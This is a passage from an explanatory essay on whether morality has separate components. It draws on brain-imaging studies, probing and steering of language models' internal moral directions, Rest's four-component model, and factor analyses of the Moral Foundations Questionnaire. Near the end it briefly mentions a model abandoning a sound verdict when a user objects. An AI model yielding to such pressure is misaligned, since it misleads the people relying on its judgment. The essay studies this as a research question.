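Liga and colleagues examined this last possibility with 23 sets of "twins", such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. The scenario is the same, but the first is a moral matter and the second is mainly one of prudence. A classifier trained on the main pairs identified the moral twin from the model's activity 90% of the time, so the models represent more than the topic. But when the researchers removed neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs, the verdicts on both twins weakened by similar amounts. Those neurons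 apparently responded to the danger on the road, whether it was to the child or the driver.

The word "morally" can also produce a false result. Researchers often break a model's activity down into "features", recurring patterns that they hope have a simple meaning. When a phrase about the harvest ended in "is morally", the features that distinguished moral from neutral prompts were 70 to 99% as active as when a moral phrase ended that way. They were much less active on moral phrases without the word.

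### What this means for domain theory

Liga and colleagues take no position on Turiel's theory. Their results count against the idea that these models have a separate mechanism for reaching moral verdicts, but domain theory doesn't need one. A child could know that hitting and messy eating are different kinds of issue and still use a single process to disapprove of both. The information the models hold about each standard is closer to what Turiel means by a domain.

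The experiment tested that information on a task that may hardly require it. A model can tell that mocking a child and avoiding the host are both bad without considering which standard applies. In Turiel's interviews, the difference between standards becomes important when an authority gives permission, but permission never comes up in these prompts.

A researcher could add "The teacher allows it" to phrases about hitting and phrases about bad manners. If the model draws Turiel's distinction, this permission should raise its acceptability ratings for bad manners more than for hitting. The researcher could then remove the moral direction and repeat the test. If the permission raised both ratings equally, that direction would have the function that domain theory assigns to moral knowledge. If the results didn't change, the model could label phrases as moral without using the moral domain in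 the way the theory expects.

People might be organised differently from the models, which learned to judge from text and have no counterpart to the guilt and empathy that Koenigs's patients had lost. To test this, a researcher could give such patients the moral pairs and the pairs about manners and prudence, and ask the same question about each. If the damage had changed only their moral verdicts, and the moral pairs were no harder than the rest, people would seem to have a specialisation that these 14 models lack.

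## Testing components by how a system represents moral content

Researchers can also look for components by comparing a system's internal states, without damaging the system. A punch and a desecrated grave should produce different patterns of activity if a person or a model handles harm and purity separately, and similar patterns if a single part handles both. Researchers can record this activity in a single session, so the test doesn't depend on which distinction the system acquired first.

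### Three patterns of similarity

To compare two moral concerns inside a language model, researchers represent each as a direction, which is a list of numbers, and calculate the cosine similarity of the two:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The dot product a · b is the first number in a times the first in b, plus the second times the second, and so on. The length |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of a's numbers.

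Suppose a tiny model's activity consists of three numbers. The first rises when someone does anything wrong, the second when someone gets hurt, and the third when someone defiles something. If the harm direction is (1, 2, 0) and the purity direction is (1, 0, 2), their dot product is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 1. Each direction has length √5, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1/5, or 0.2. Other directions could give very different cosines.

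| Pattern | Harm | Purity | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared direction | (5, 1, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 0.96 |
| Unrelated directions | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 0 |
| Distinct but related directions | (1, 2, 0) | (1, 0, 2) | 0.2 |

A single shared direction for moral content would fit a theory that traces morality to one source, while unrelated directions would fit a theory of entirely separate modules. Distinct but related directions are harder to interpret, because a monist can point to what they share and a pluralist to how they differ. Most evidence from brains and language models seems to fit this mixed case.

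### Overlapping activity in the brain

In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) scanned 64 people while they judged short descriptions of misconduct. Brain areas that people use to think about other minds responded more to violations of the moral foundations than to breaches of convention. Yet each foundation had its own pattern of activity across the cortex, and the responses varied with people's politics. According to a news release from UC Santa Barbara, a machine-learning program could reliably identify from brain activity which foundation a person was judging. Hopp concluded that monism and pluralism are not necessarily incompatible.

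An earlier, smaller study found fewer distinctions. Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, had 27 people rate the wrongness of acts in 120 one-sentence stories. They split care into physical and emotional harm and added liberty, which made seven moral categories. Breaches of social norms were an eighth category. They then looked for patterns of brain activity that varied with the category and were uncorrelated with each other.

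Khoudary and colleagues found two clear patterns, which together accounted for 47.5% of the variation that brain activity shared with the categories. One separated social norms from loyalty, purity, physical harm, fairness and liberty, and the other separated physical harm from loyalty, fairness and social norms. The team had decided beforehand that a result like this would strongly support pluralism in general but only weakly support these particular foundations. One pattern per foundation would have been strong evidence that the brain is organised the way Moral Foundations Theory describes the mind. The actual result doesn't refute the theory, though, because the theory is about the mind and does not assign each foundation its own place in the brain.

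Differences in how wrong participants thought the acts were could explain part of the result, such as a pattern that separates impurity from breaches of social norms. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average wrongness rating was 1.2 for breaches of social norms, about 2.2 for disloyalty and about 3.1 for impurity.

### Five foundations in fourteen models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu and colleagues looked for the five usual moral foundations in seven pretrained models and the post-trained version of each. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

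The team started with the stories Khoudary and colleagues used and had another language model write more, for a total of about 200 per category. In one new story about emotional harm, a girl points and smirks when a stranger drops a phone. The researchers calculated a model's care direction by taking its average activity over the care stories and subtracting its average over stories about breaches of social norms. They chose social norms because of Turiel's distinction between morality and convention.

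They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. For care, for example, they measured how far the model's activity on each post lay along the care direction, then compared care posts with baseline posts. The two groups differed significantly in all 35 combinations of pretrained model and foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 times the typical spread of scores within a group. Because these models had not been post-trained, they must have learned the distinctions by predicting text.

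The separation was modest. In a typical pretrained model, a random authority post would score higher than a random baseline post about 61% of the time, and a loyalty post about 56% of the time, against 50% by chance. Yu and colleagues reported only each model's best layer, chosen from those where the difference was in the expected direction. In the smaller pretrained Llama model, the difference was reversed in about a third of the layers. Still, it is impressive that directions learned from tidy one-sentence stories carried over at all to Reddit arguments.

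The baseline also limits what this test can show. The paper sometimes describes the baseline posts as examples of social norms and sometimes as non-moral. If they were non-moral, the comparison did not test Turiel's distinction. Either way, a model with only one moral direction could pass the test for all five foundations, because care posts and loyalty posts would both lie further along that direction than the baseline posts.

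Post-training changed the separations differently across models. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and for sanctity by 0.25 in the Mistral model. In the smallest Qwen model, it reduced all five separations by between 0.09 and 0.34, while the largest Llama model changed little. Each comparison used the layer where the pretrained version had done best, which favours finding a decline, so the increases are more convincing than the decreases. A psychologist who studied only finished chatbots might mistake one developer's training choices for a fact about which moral concerns are most distinct.

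### What the foundations share

Reblitz-Richardson's study of the angles between foundations during training also examined fully pretrained models. In OLMo-2 1B, the average cosine between the directions for six foundations was 0.26 at a middle layer. In the tiny model above, the cosine is 0.2 because the shared number contributes 1 to a squared length of 5. By the same reasoning, a cosine of 0.26 means that about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six.

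To test whether any six concepts would overlap this much, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, grammatical number and topic. The average cosine similarity between these probes was only 0.013, so the overlap among the foundations does not come only from comparing marked sentences with neutral ones.

Using the same neutral statements for every concept can make the concepts appear to share a part when they don't. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral concepts with a single set of 40 neutral statements, the average cosine between probes rose to 0.53 because each probe had partly learned the features of those statements. This problem did not affect the moral probes, because each moral sentence had its own matched neutral sentence.

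But tense, topic and grammatical number have little to do with one another, so it is unsurprising that their directions were nearly unrelated. Six kinds of illness would be a fairer comparison because, like the moral concerns, they belong to one family. If their directions also had an average cosine of about 0.26, the moral result would show only that moral concerns form a family, which is not in dispute.

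The directions also depend heavily on the sentences used to find them. For a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson calculated each foundation's direction twice, once from the study's own sentences and once from 30 published stories. The cosine between a foundation's two directions was only 0.07 to 0.21. Within either set, the cosine between different foundations' directions averaged about 0.4 or more. So a care direction typically resembled a fairness direction from the same set more than it resembled the care direction from the other set. With only five stories per foundation, noise must explain some of this, but it is still hard to be confident that either direction represents care in general.

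### The groups the theory predicts

Researchers who use Moral Foundations Theory often sort the foundations into two categories. Care and fairness are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, and Reblitz-Richardson adds liberty to this category. Loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. If a model's activity reflected these categories, its activity should be more similar for foundations in the same category than for foundations in different ones.

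| Prediction | Yu and colleagues, 14 models | Reblitz-Richardson, three layers of OLMo-2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness is closer to care than to authority | False in 12 models | False in all three layers |
| Loyalty is close to authority | True in all 14 | The closest pair among the usual five foundations in all three |
| Sanctity is close to loyalty and authority | Sanctity is isolated in 12 models | Fairly close to authority, but not to loyalty |

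The studies used different models, sentences and measures, so their agreement about fairness, loyalty and authority is worth taking seriously. Yu and colleagues suggest that the three are close partly because developers train models to comply. Such training might explain why some of the three moved closer together after post-training, but loyalty and authority were already close in all seven pretrained models.

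Reblitz-Richardson also tested the two groups directly. In the middle layer, the average cosine was 0.265 within the predicted groups and 0.260 between them. There are ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, and the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. Even a first-place rank would have had a one in ten chance of occurring by luck, so the test could not have met the usual standard of one in twenty. The study found no sign of the two groups, but it could easily have missed a small effect.

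Results from people are also mixed. Khoudary and colleagues found no significant difference in brain activity between the two groups. They found one after leaving out authority, but they chose this comparison because of a pattern in the same data, so researchers need to repeat it with new people. *The Moral Foundations MRI Collection* (Hopp, Youk and colleagues) combines scans of 152 people from four studies, which should make such a test easier.

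The absence of the two groups counts only slightly against Moral Foundations Theory. Psychologists proposed the groups because liberals mainly moralise care and fairness, while conservatives moralise all five foundations. But two concerns can appeal to the same people without the brain representing them similarly. Yu and colleagues also cite evidence that the grouping varies between cultures.

The results fit less well with Yu and colleagues' claim that language models separate morality into several "irreducible" dimensions. Their own comparisons suggest three clusters: care, sanctity, and a group containing fairness, loyalty and authority. When they broke the models' activity into finer features, care divided into physical suffering and emotional distress. The same models could support three components, five or dozens, depending on how finely a researcher analyzes them.

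### Would any set of categories pass?

A probe trained on a theory's categories will usually find those categories if they differ in any consistent way. Suppose a researcher groups misdeeds by where they happen (kitchens, schools, offices, churches or roads) and compares each group with the same set of breaches of manners. She would easily find five directions, because each place has its own vocabulary. The directions would share whatever distinguishes misdeeds from bad manners and otherwise differ. This pattern of distinct but related directions would not show that people have a separate moral sense for each place.

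Matched neutral sentences would remove much of this difference, because a theft in a kitchen would be paired with an ordinary kitchen scene. But they can't remove words tied to the misdeed itself. Betrayal usually involves friends or countries, and desecration usually involves graves or temples, so a probe can separate loyalty from sanctity by subject matter alone.

The theory can also influence how researchers label what they find. Yu and colleagues selected the features closest to each foundation's direction, then gave a language model definitions of the five foundations and asked which one, if any, each feature matched. The model labelled one feature "fairness" although it responds to discussions of the strength of medical evidence, and another "authority" although it responds to job titles such as "assistant professor". Human experts checked these labels, but the model would probably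 have chosen "scientific rigour" and "academic rank" if it had been given definitions of those instead.

*Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference*, a brain study that used different categories, reported four main dimensions: virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion. Each had its own pattern of activity, and all four also engaged some of the same areas, much as Hopp and colleagues found for the foundations. The two divisions of morality can't both be the only correct one, so finding both shared and distinct activity is not enough to show that either is.

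Language models raise a further problem because people wrote their training text. People complain about traitors, cheats and blasphemers in different words, and a model has to learn those differences to predict what comes next. The differences could reflect five moral foundations that people have, but they would also appear if the foundations were only five popular subjects. Probes are very likely to succeed under either explanation, so their success has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

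Reblitz-Richardson therefore also grouped OLMo-2 7B's activity by similarity, without using the sentences' foundation labels. The groups' agreement with the foundations was at most 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The foundations are easy to find if you know what to look for, but they are not the main way the activity differs between moral sentences. They could still be real, because differences in subject or style could simply be larger.

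### Controls that could tell the theories apart

A fairer test would give rival theories the same chance to succeed. Reblitz-Richardson mentions Morality-as-Cooperation, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation. It treats respect for property and fair division as separate, whereas Moral Foundations Theory would most naturally place both under fairness. A researcher could train a probe on stories about unequal slices of cake, then test it on stories about stolen bicycles and on stories about disobedience. If fairness is a single component, the probe should do much better on the theft stories than on the disobedience stories. The researcher should match the stories for vocabulary and seriousness and use the same number for each theory.

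A harm-based theory is harder to test this way. According to the Theory of Dyadic Morality, which Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein defend, people judge an act wrong to the extent that they see it as harming someone. Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions for the foundations favour pluralism over this theory. But someone could distinguish burning a flag from breaking a person's arm even if all her moral judgments depended on perceived harm, which is all that harm theorists claim.

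A researcher could test that claim by asking people how harmful and how wrong each act seems, and then finding pairs of acts from different foundations that seem equally harmful. If a language model's verdicts on the two acts still differ in the way people's do, perceived harm can't fully explain its verdicts. If the model judges both acts equally wrong, the separate directions may represent only what the acts are about.

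Emotional content needs similar treatment. Yu and colleagues used a program that scores how positive or negative a text's words are, and found that the moral stories were not consistently more negative than the social-norm stories. The loyalty stories scored as the most positive category. But a program that scores words can easily miss what is unpleasant about a girl smirking at a stranger, so human ratings would be better. It would also help to include non-moral stories about equally upsetting events, such as a child losing a parent to illness. If the moral directions respond just as strongly to those stories, the feature they share is probably distress.

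Researchers can also test how a model represents a conflict between two components. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more pain. If the model represents such a dilemma by combining the two concerns, the dilemma's direction should overlap more with the directions for care and authority than with those for unrelated foundations.

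Averaged across layers, the two relevant foundations accounted for 9.1% of a dilemma's direction, compared with 3.9% for pairs of irrelevant ones. The way the researcher sorted the sentences nearly guaranteed that a probe would succeed, but it did not guarantee this result. Shared vocabulary could still explain it, since a dilemma about a nurse and a protocol contains words typical of both care and authority. More than 90% of the direction came from something else, perhaps the experience of conflict between values that the stories describe, or just their narrative style.

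### From reading a distinction to using it

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that the model doesn't use, just as you can tell that an old light bulb is on by its warmth, though the warmth doesn't light the room. Brain scans have the same limitation, because a program can identify which moral foundation a judgment concerns from brain activity that accompanies the judgment but doesn't help produce it.

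To test whether the models use their directions, Yu and colleagues steered the models by adding or subtracting each direction from a model's activity while it answered a questionnaire about the foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the chosen foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The two exceptions were care and authority in the post-trained Qwen3 model. At the strengths used, steering lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked, so it did not broadly impair the models.

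This is better evidence than a successful probe, but 68 out of 70 is less decisive than it sounds. A combination counted as a success if steering worked at any one layer, and the models have dozens of layers. Small pushes in almost any direction tend to have roughly proportional effects, and about half of them should raise the score by chance. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, so we don't know how many of those would also have passed.

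Steering a model towards care might also make it agree more with every statement, which would raise its care score without affecting care in particular. Yu and colleagues partly addressed this by pushing the models away from authority and towards care, then giving them a different questionnaire about general values and correcting for any tendency to agree. They predicted that concern for others would rise and attachment to tradition and conformity would fall. The changes went in the predicted direction in 76% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, but the cases were not independent because some scores were averages of others. Four models matched every prediction, including a prediction about political views, and one model matched none.

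Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a foundation's direction from OLMo-2 7B changed the model's continuations of text about that foundation more than its continuations of text about the others. Adding the direction also had selective effects, but the largest came from additions so strong that they moved the model's activity far outside its normal range. These experiments had no random directions for comparison either, and Reblitz-Richardson calls them preliminary.

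Selective effects matter because a model can label moral concerns separately and still use the same mechanism to judge them. The attention heads that treated theft and bad manners alike suggest this. A researcher could steer along each of the five directions in turn and record all five foundation scores each time, giving 25 results. Suppose steering towards care raises the care score by 0.5 points and the others by 0.1, and the other four directions are just as selective. If random directions have no such effect, the model has five distinctions that can influence its answers separately. If steering along any of the five directions raises all five scores by about 0.5, the directions may represent different things, but they affect the model's answers in the same way.

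## Testing whether components vary separately across individuals

Some people notice every humiliating remark at a meeting but never speak up, while others would confront anyone but seldom notice that anything is wrong. Both kinds of person should be fairly common if moral sensitivity and moral courage are separate abilities. A psychologist can look for them by testing many healthy people once, without knowing which ability anyone acquired first. The reasoning is similar to that behind a double dissociation, but it uses everyone in the sample, not just the most striking cases.

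Suppose she gives 500 adults two tests of sensitivity and two tests of courage, then calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. Here are three results she might get.

| Pair of tests | Separate abilities, good tests | One ability, good tests | One ability, poor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sensitivity tests | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The two courage tests | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| A sensitivity test and a courage test | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

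The first column is evidence that sensitivity and courage are separate parts, because people's scores on one sensitivity test predict their scores on the other but only weakly predict their courage. In the last column, sensitivity and courage also seem almost unrelated, but scores on the two sensitivity tests are barely related either, because all four tests measure the same ability badly. If the psychologist had used only one test of each kind, she could easily have mistaken this case for the first.

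The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck, mood or scoring mistakes. Unreliable tests weaken a correlation as follows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

In the last column the true correlation is 1 and each test has a reliability of 0.2, which gives 0.2.

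A high correlation can also be misleading, because separate components can vary together. People with long left legs have long right legs, for example, and good parents might make their children both more observant and braver. So a low correlation between reliable tests is good evidence against a single ability, but a high correlation is compatible with either a single ability or separate components.

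### Rest's four components

Rest's model suits this kind of test well because he proposed four different ways people can fail, but no order of development. Bebeau (2008), in *Promoting Ethical Development and Professionalism*, applies the model to professionals. Someone with a fully developed professional identity, who sees her responsibilities as part of who she is, may still miss a moral problem or fail to carry out a good plan. Bebeau counts this identity as one of the four capacities, replacing Rest's motivation.

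Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, reviews tests of sensitivity, including one that Bebeau, Rest and a colleague gave to dental students in 1985. The students observed a professional interaction, took the dentist's role and said what they would recommend and why. They scored well if they noticed, for instance, that the patient had not understood the state of his teeth. Their scores correlated with their scores on Rest's moral judgment questionnaire at 0.51 among first-year students and 0.24 among third-year students.

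The sensitivity test had a reliability of 0.61 among the first-year students and 0.78 among the third-year students. If the judgment questionnaire had a reliability of 0.80, the true correlations would be about 0.73 and 0.30. So unreliable testing may have hidden a close connection among the first-year students, but it can't explain why the connection was weaker among the third-year students, whose scores were more reliable.

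Chance might explain this result. The correlation of 0.24 among third-year students was not statistically significant. It would have been in a group of about 70, so the group must have been smaller. With so few students, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from zero to 0.45. Another possible explanation is that dental school taught students to spot ethical problems without changing how they reasoned about them, since the third-year students scored higher on sensitivity. Rest's model allows for this kind of separate change.

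More recent studies of nurses and nursing students found stronger connections. *Professional Identity as a Mechanism Linking Moral Sensitivity to Moral Courage* reports on 1,049 clinical nurses. *Psychometric validation of the Chinese version of the ethical decision-making competence scale* reports on nursing students in mainland China.

| Components | Correlation | People tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and judgment | 0.51 | First-year dental students |
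| Sensitivity and judgment | 0.24 | Third-year dental students |
| Sensitivity and motivation (measured as professional identity) | 0.33 | Nurses |
| Sensitivity and character (measured as courage) | 0.52 | Nurses |
| Motivation (measured as professional identity) and character (measured as courage) | 0.54 | Nurses |
| Motivation and action | 0.73 | Nursing students |

The nursing students' answers fell into four groups that closely matched Rest's components, but motivation and action were hard to tell apart. Their correlation was 0.73, which means they shared about 53% of their variation. The researchers suggest that Chinese hospitals have such clear routines that nurses can act on their motives without much difficulty. The format may also have contributed, because scales like these usually ask people to rate themselves, and a student who likes to think of herself as conscientious will tend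 to give herself high marks throughout. This is less likely to have affected the dental students' results, because they took two very different kinds of test.

Definitions can also raise the correlations. Jordan found that some researchers define sensitivity as recognising a moral issue, while others also require people to consider the issue important. Someone who considers a patient's welfare more important than profit already shows much of what Rest called motivation. Under the second definition, sensitivity and motivation would correlate even if noticing a problem were unrelated to caring about it.

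These figures count against the idea that the four components are independent, but most are also too low to come from reliable tests of a single ability. A better study would measure each component in at least two ways, for example by asking both nurses and their colleagues how brave the nurses are.

### How many foundations the questionnaires find

Researchers have used the same approach on a much larger scale to test Moral Foundations Theory. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire has 30 questions, six for each of the five usual foundations. Half ask how relevant a consideration, such as whether someone was cruel, is to judging right and wrong. The rest ask whether people agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history".

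Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why people's answers to different questions correlate. If the theory is right about how people differ, there should be five factors, each linked to the six questions written for it.

*Remapping the foundations of morality* (Zakharin and Bates, 2021) describes how, in 2011, Graham and colleagues tested whether the components vary separately, using answers from 34,476 people, mostly from Western countries. A model with five correlated factors fitted better than the alternatives they tried, but not well. The comparative fit index, a common measure of fit, is 0 for a model that does no better than assuming all the answers are unrelated, and 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.95, but the five-factor model reached 0.82. Its fit varied little by region, from 0.81 in Western Europe to 0.88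 in Eastern Europe.

Other researchers had more trouble finding the five foundations. Iurino and Saucier gave a shorter version of the questionnaire to 8,055 people in 27 countries. They also found five factors, but the questions did not group as the theory predicts. Two other teams found only two factors, and the structure differed between the United States and Australia.

Zakharin and Bates tried to improve the five-factor model by adding to it step by step. They developed the new model on half of a British sample, checked it on the other half and then tested it on four other samples, which included people from the United States, Australia and China. The largest of these had 7,130 people.

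| Model | Fit among the 7,130 people |
|---|---|
| Two factors | 0.750 |
| Five foundations | 0.813 |
| … plus the two question formats | 0.877 |
| … plus binding and individualizing groups | 0.913 |
| … plus two more foundations | 0.931 |
| … plus a left–right tilt | 0.955 |
| … plus a tendency to give high ratings | 0.971 |

The final model has seven foundations. Care and fairness kept all their questions. Loyalty split into loyalty to country and loyalty to family and community, and purity split into disgust at unnatural acts and a more religious "sanctity". Zakharin and Bates report that the model fitted well in all four of the other samples. This is better evidence of stability than the five-factor model had.

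But adding the two new foundations improved the fit by only 0.018, while allowing for the two question formats improved it by 0.064. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) also found that allowing for the formats greatly improved the fit in data from 464,229 people. Much of the misfit therefore came from the question formats rather than the number of foundations.

The final model also has 232 adjustable parameters, against 100 for the plain five-factor model, and extra parameters nearly always improve the fit. Zakharin and Bates set a threshold of 0.95 on a related index that penalises extra parameters. Their model scored 0.941 in the full British sample and 0.951 among the 7,130 people. It is the best available account of this questionnaire, but it is not decisive evidence for seven foundations over five.

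The number of factors also depends on what researchers ask about, since a questionnaire with no questions about bravery cannot produce a factor for bravery. A revised version of the questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality, which makes six foundations. *Mapping morality with a compass* (2018) introduced a questionnaire for the rival theory of Morality-as-Cooperation and found support for that theory's seven factors, which are different from the seven that Zakharin and Bates found, but not for the five foundations.

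Factors also describe how people differ, but a part of the mind may vary little from one person to the next. If everyone disliked cruelty equally, care would not appear as a factor, even if it were an inborn reaction as Haidt proposed. Conversely, a political party could create a factor by persuading its supporters both to take pride in their country's history and to admire obedient soldiers. Voters' answers on the two would then correlate, although no inborn reaction connected them. The seven-factor model puts both under loyalty to country.

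### Treating language models as a population

A researcher could give the same tests to 50 language models and calculate the same correlations. Poor reliability would be less of a problem because fatigue and attempts to impress her would not affect the scores, and she could repeat each test as often as she liked.

The models are not 50 independent individuals, however. Many learned from overlapping text, and those from one developer often share a training recipe or even the same starting weights. Suppose the 50 models come from five families of ten. If n is the number of models, m the number in each family, and a and b measure how alike the members of a family are on each of the two tests, then

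effective number of models ≈ n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × a × b)

With a and b both 0.8, this is 50 ÷ 6.76, or about 7. If the two abilities were unrelated, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of around 0.14, positive or negative, in 50 independent models, but around 0.37 in these 50. A careless researcher could report the larger correlation as a finding.

General ability causes another problem. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better on many tests at once, so sensitivity and judgment may correlate only because both depend on reading a story carefully. Suppose their correlation is 0.60 and each correlates at 0.75 with a test of general knowledge. Among models with equal general knowledge, the correlation would be

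(0.60 − 0.75 × 0.75) ÷ (1 − 0.75²) ≈ 0.09

The apparent connection nearly disappears. Developers' choices can have the opposite effect. If one company trains its models to notice risks and another trains its models to stand by their answers, the two abilities will look unrelated or even opposed because the companies trained for different things.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026) shows how far current tests are from this kind of analysis. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then showed them the same cases with distractions, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat about something else. A sensitive model should list much the same features both times. The researchers turned the features into lists of numbers and calculated their cosine similarity.

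The average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86 for every model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for pairs of unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but apparently not what those features were about. A much smaller model did far worse, sometimes scoring no higher than unrelated cases, so the test can detect failure. The result is more encouraging than that of a broader assessment of moral competence by Kilov and others (2025).

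The study measures only sensitivity, so it reports no correlations between components. The eight models' average scores also lie within 0.06 of each other, and with so little variation, sensitivity would seem to have little to do with other components even if they were related. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same generic list every time. Such a model would look highly sensitive, but its score would not show whether sensitivity and judgment are separate.

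To compare components, a researcher could add a test of judgment in which lofty language does not raise the score, and a test of whether a model abandons a sound verdict when a user objects, as Huang and Cai did with the poisoned cookies. She could also create her own population of models, instead of collecting finished chatbots, by training copies of one pretrained model. She would train some copies to notice moral problems, some to reason about them and some to keep a sound verdict when a user objects, using several random seeds for each. If training on one ability reliably improved it without changing the others, the abilities would be separable in that model, however they correlated among commercial chatbots.

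Even this would not show how the abilities vary among people. A nurse who reports a surgeon's mistake may lose her job, and nurses differ in courage partly because they cope differently with that fear. A model faces no comparable risk when it sticks to its verdict about the cookies, so firmness might correlate with sensitivity among models in a way that courage does not among nurses.
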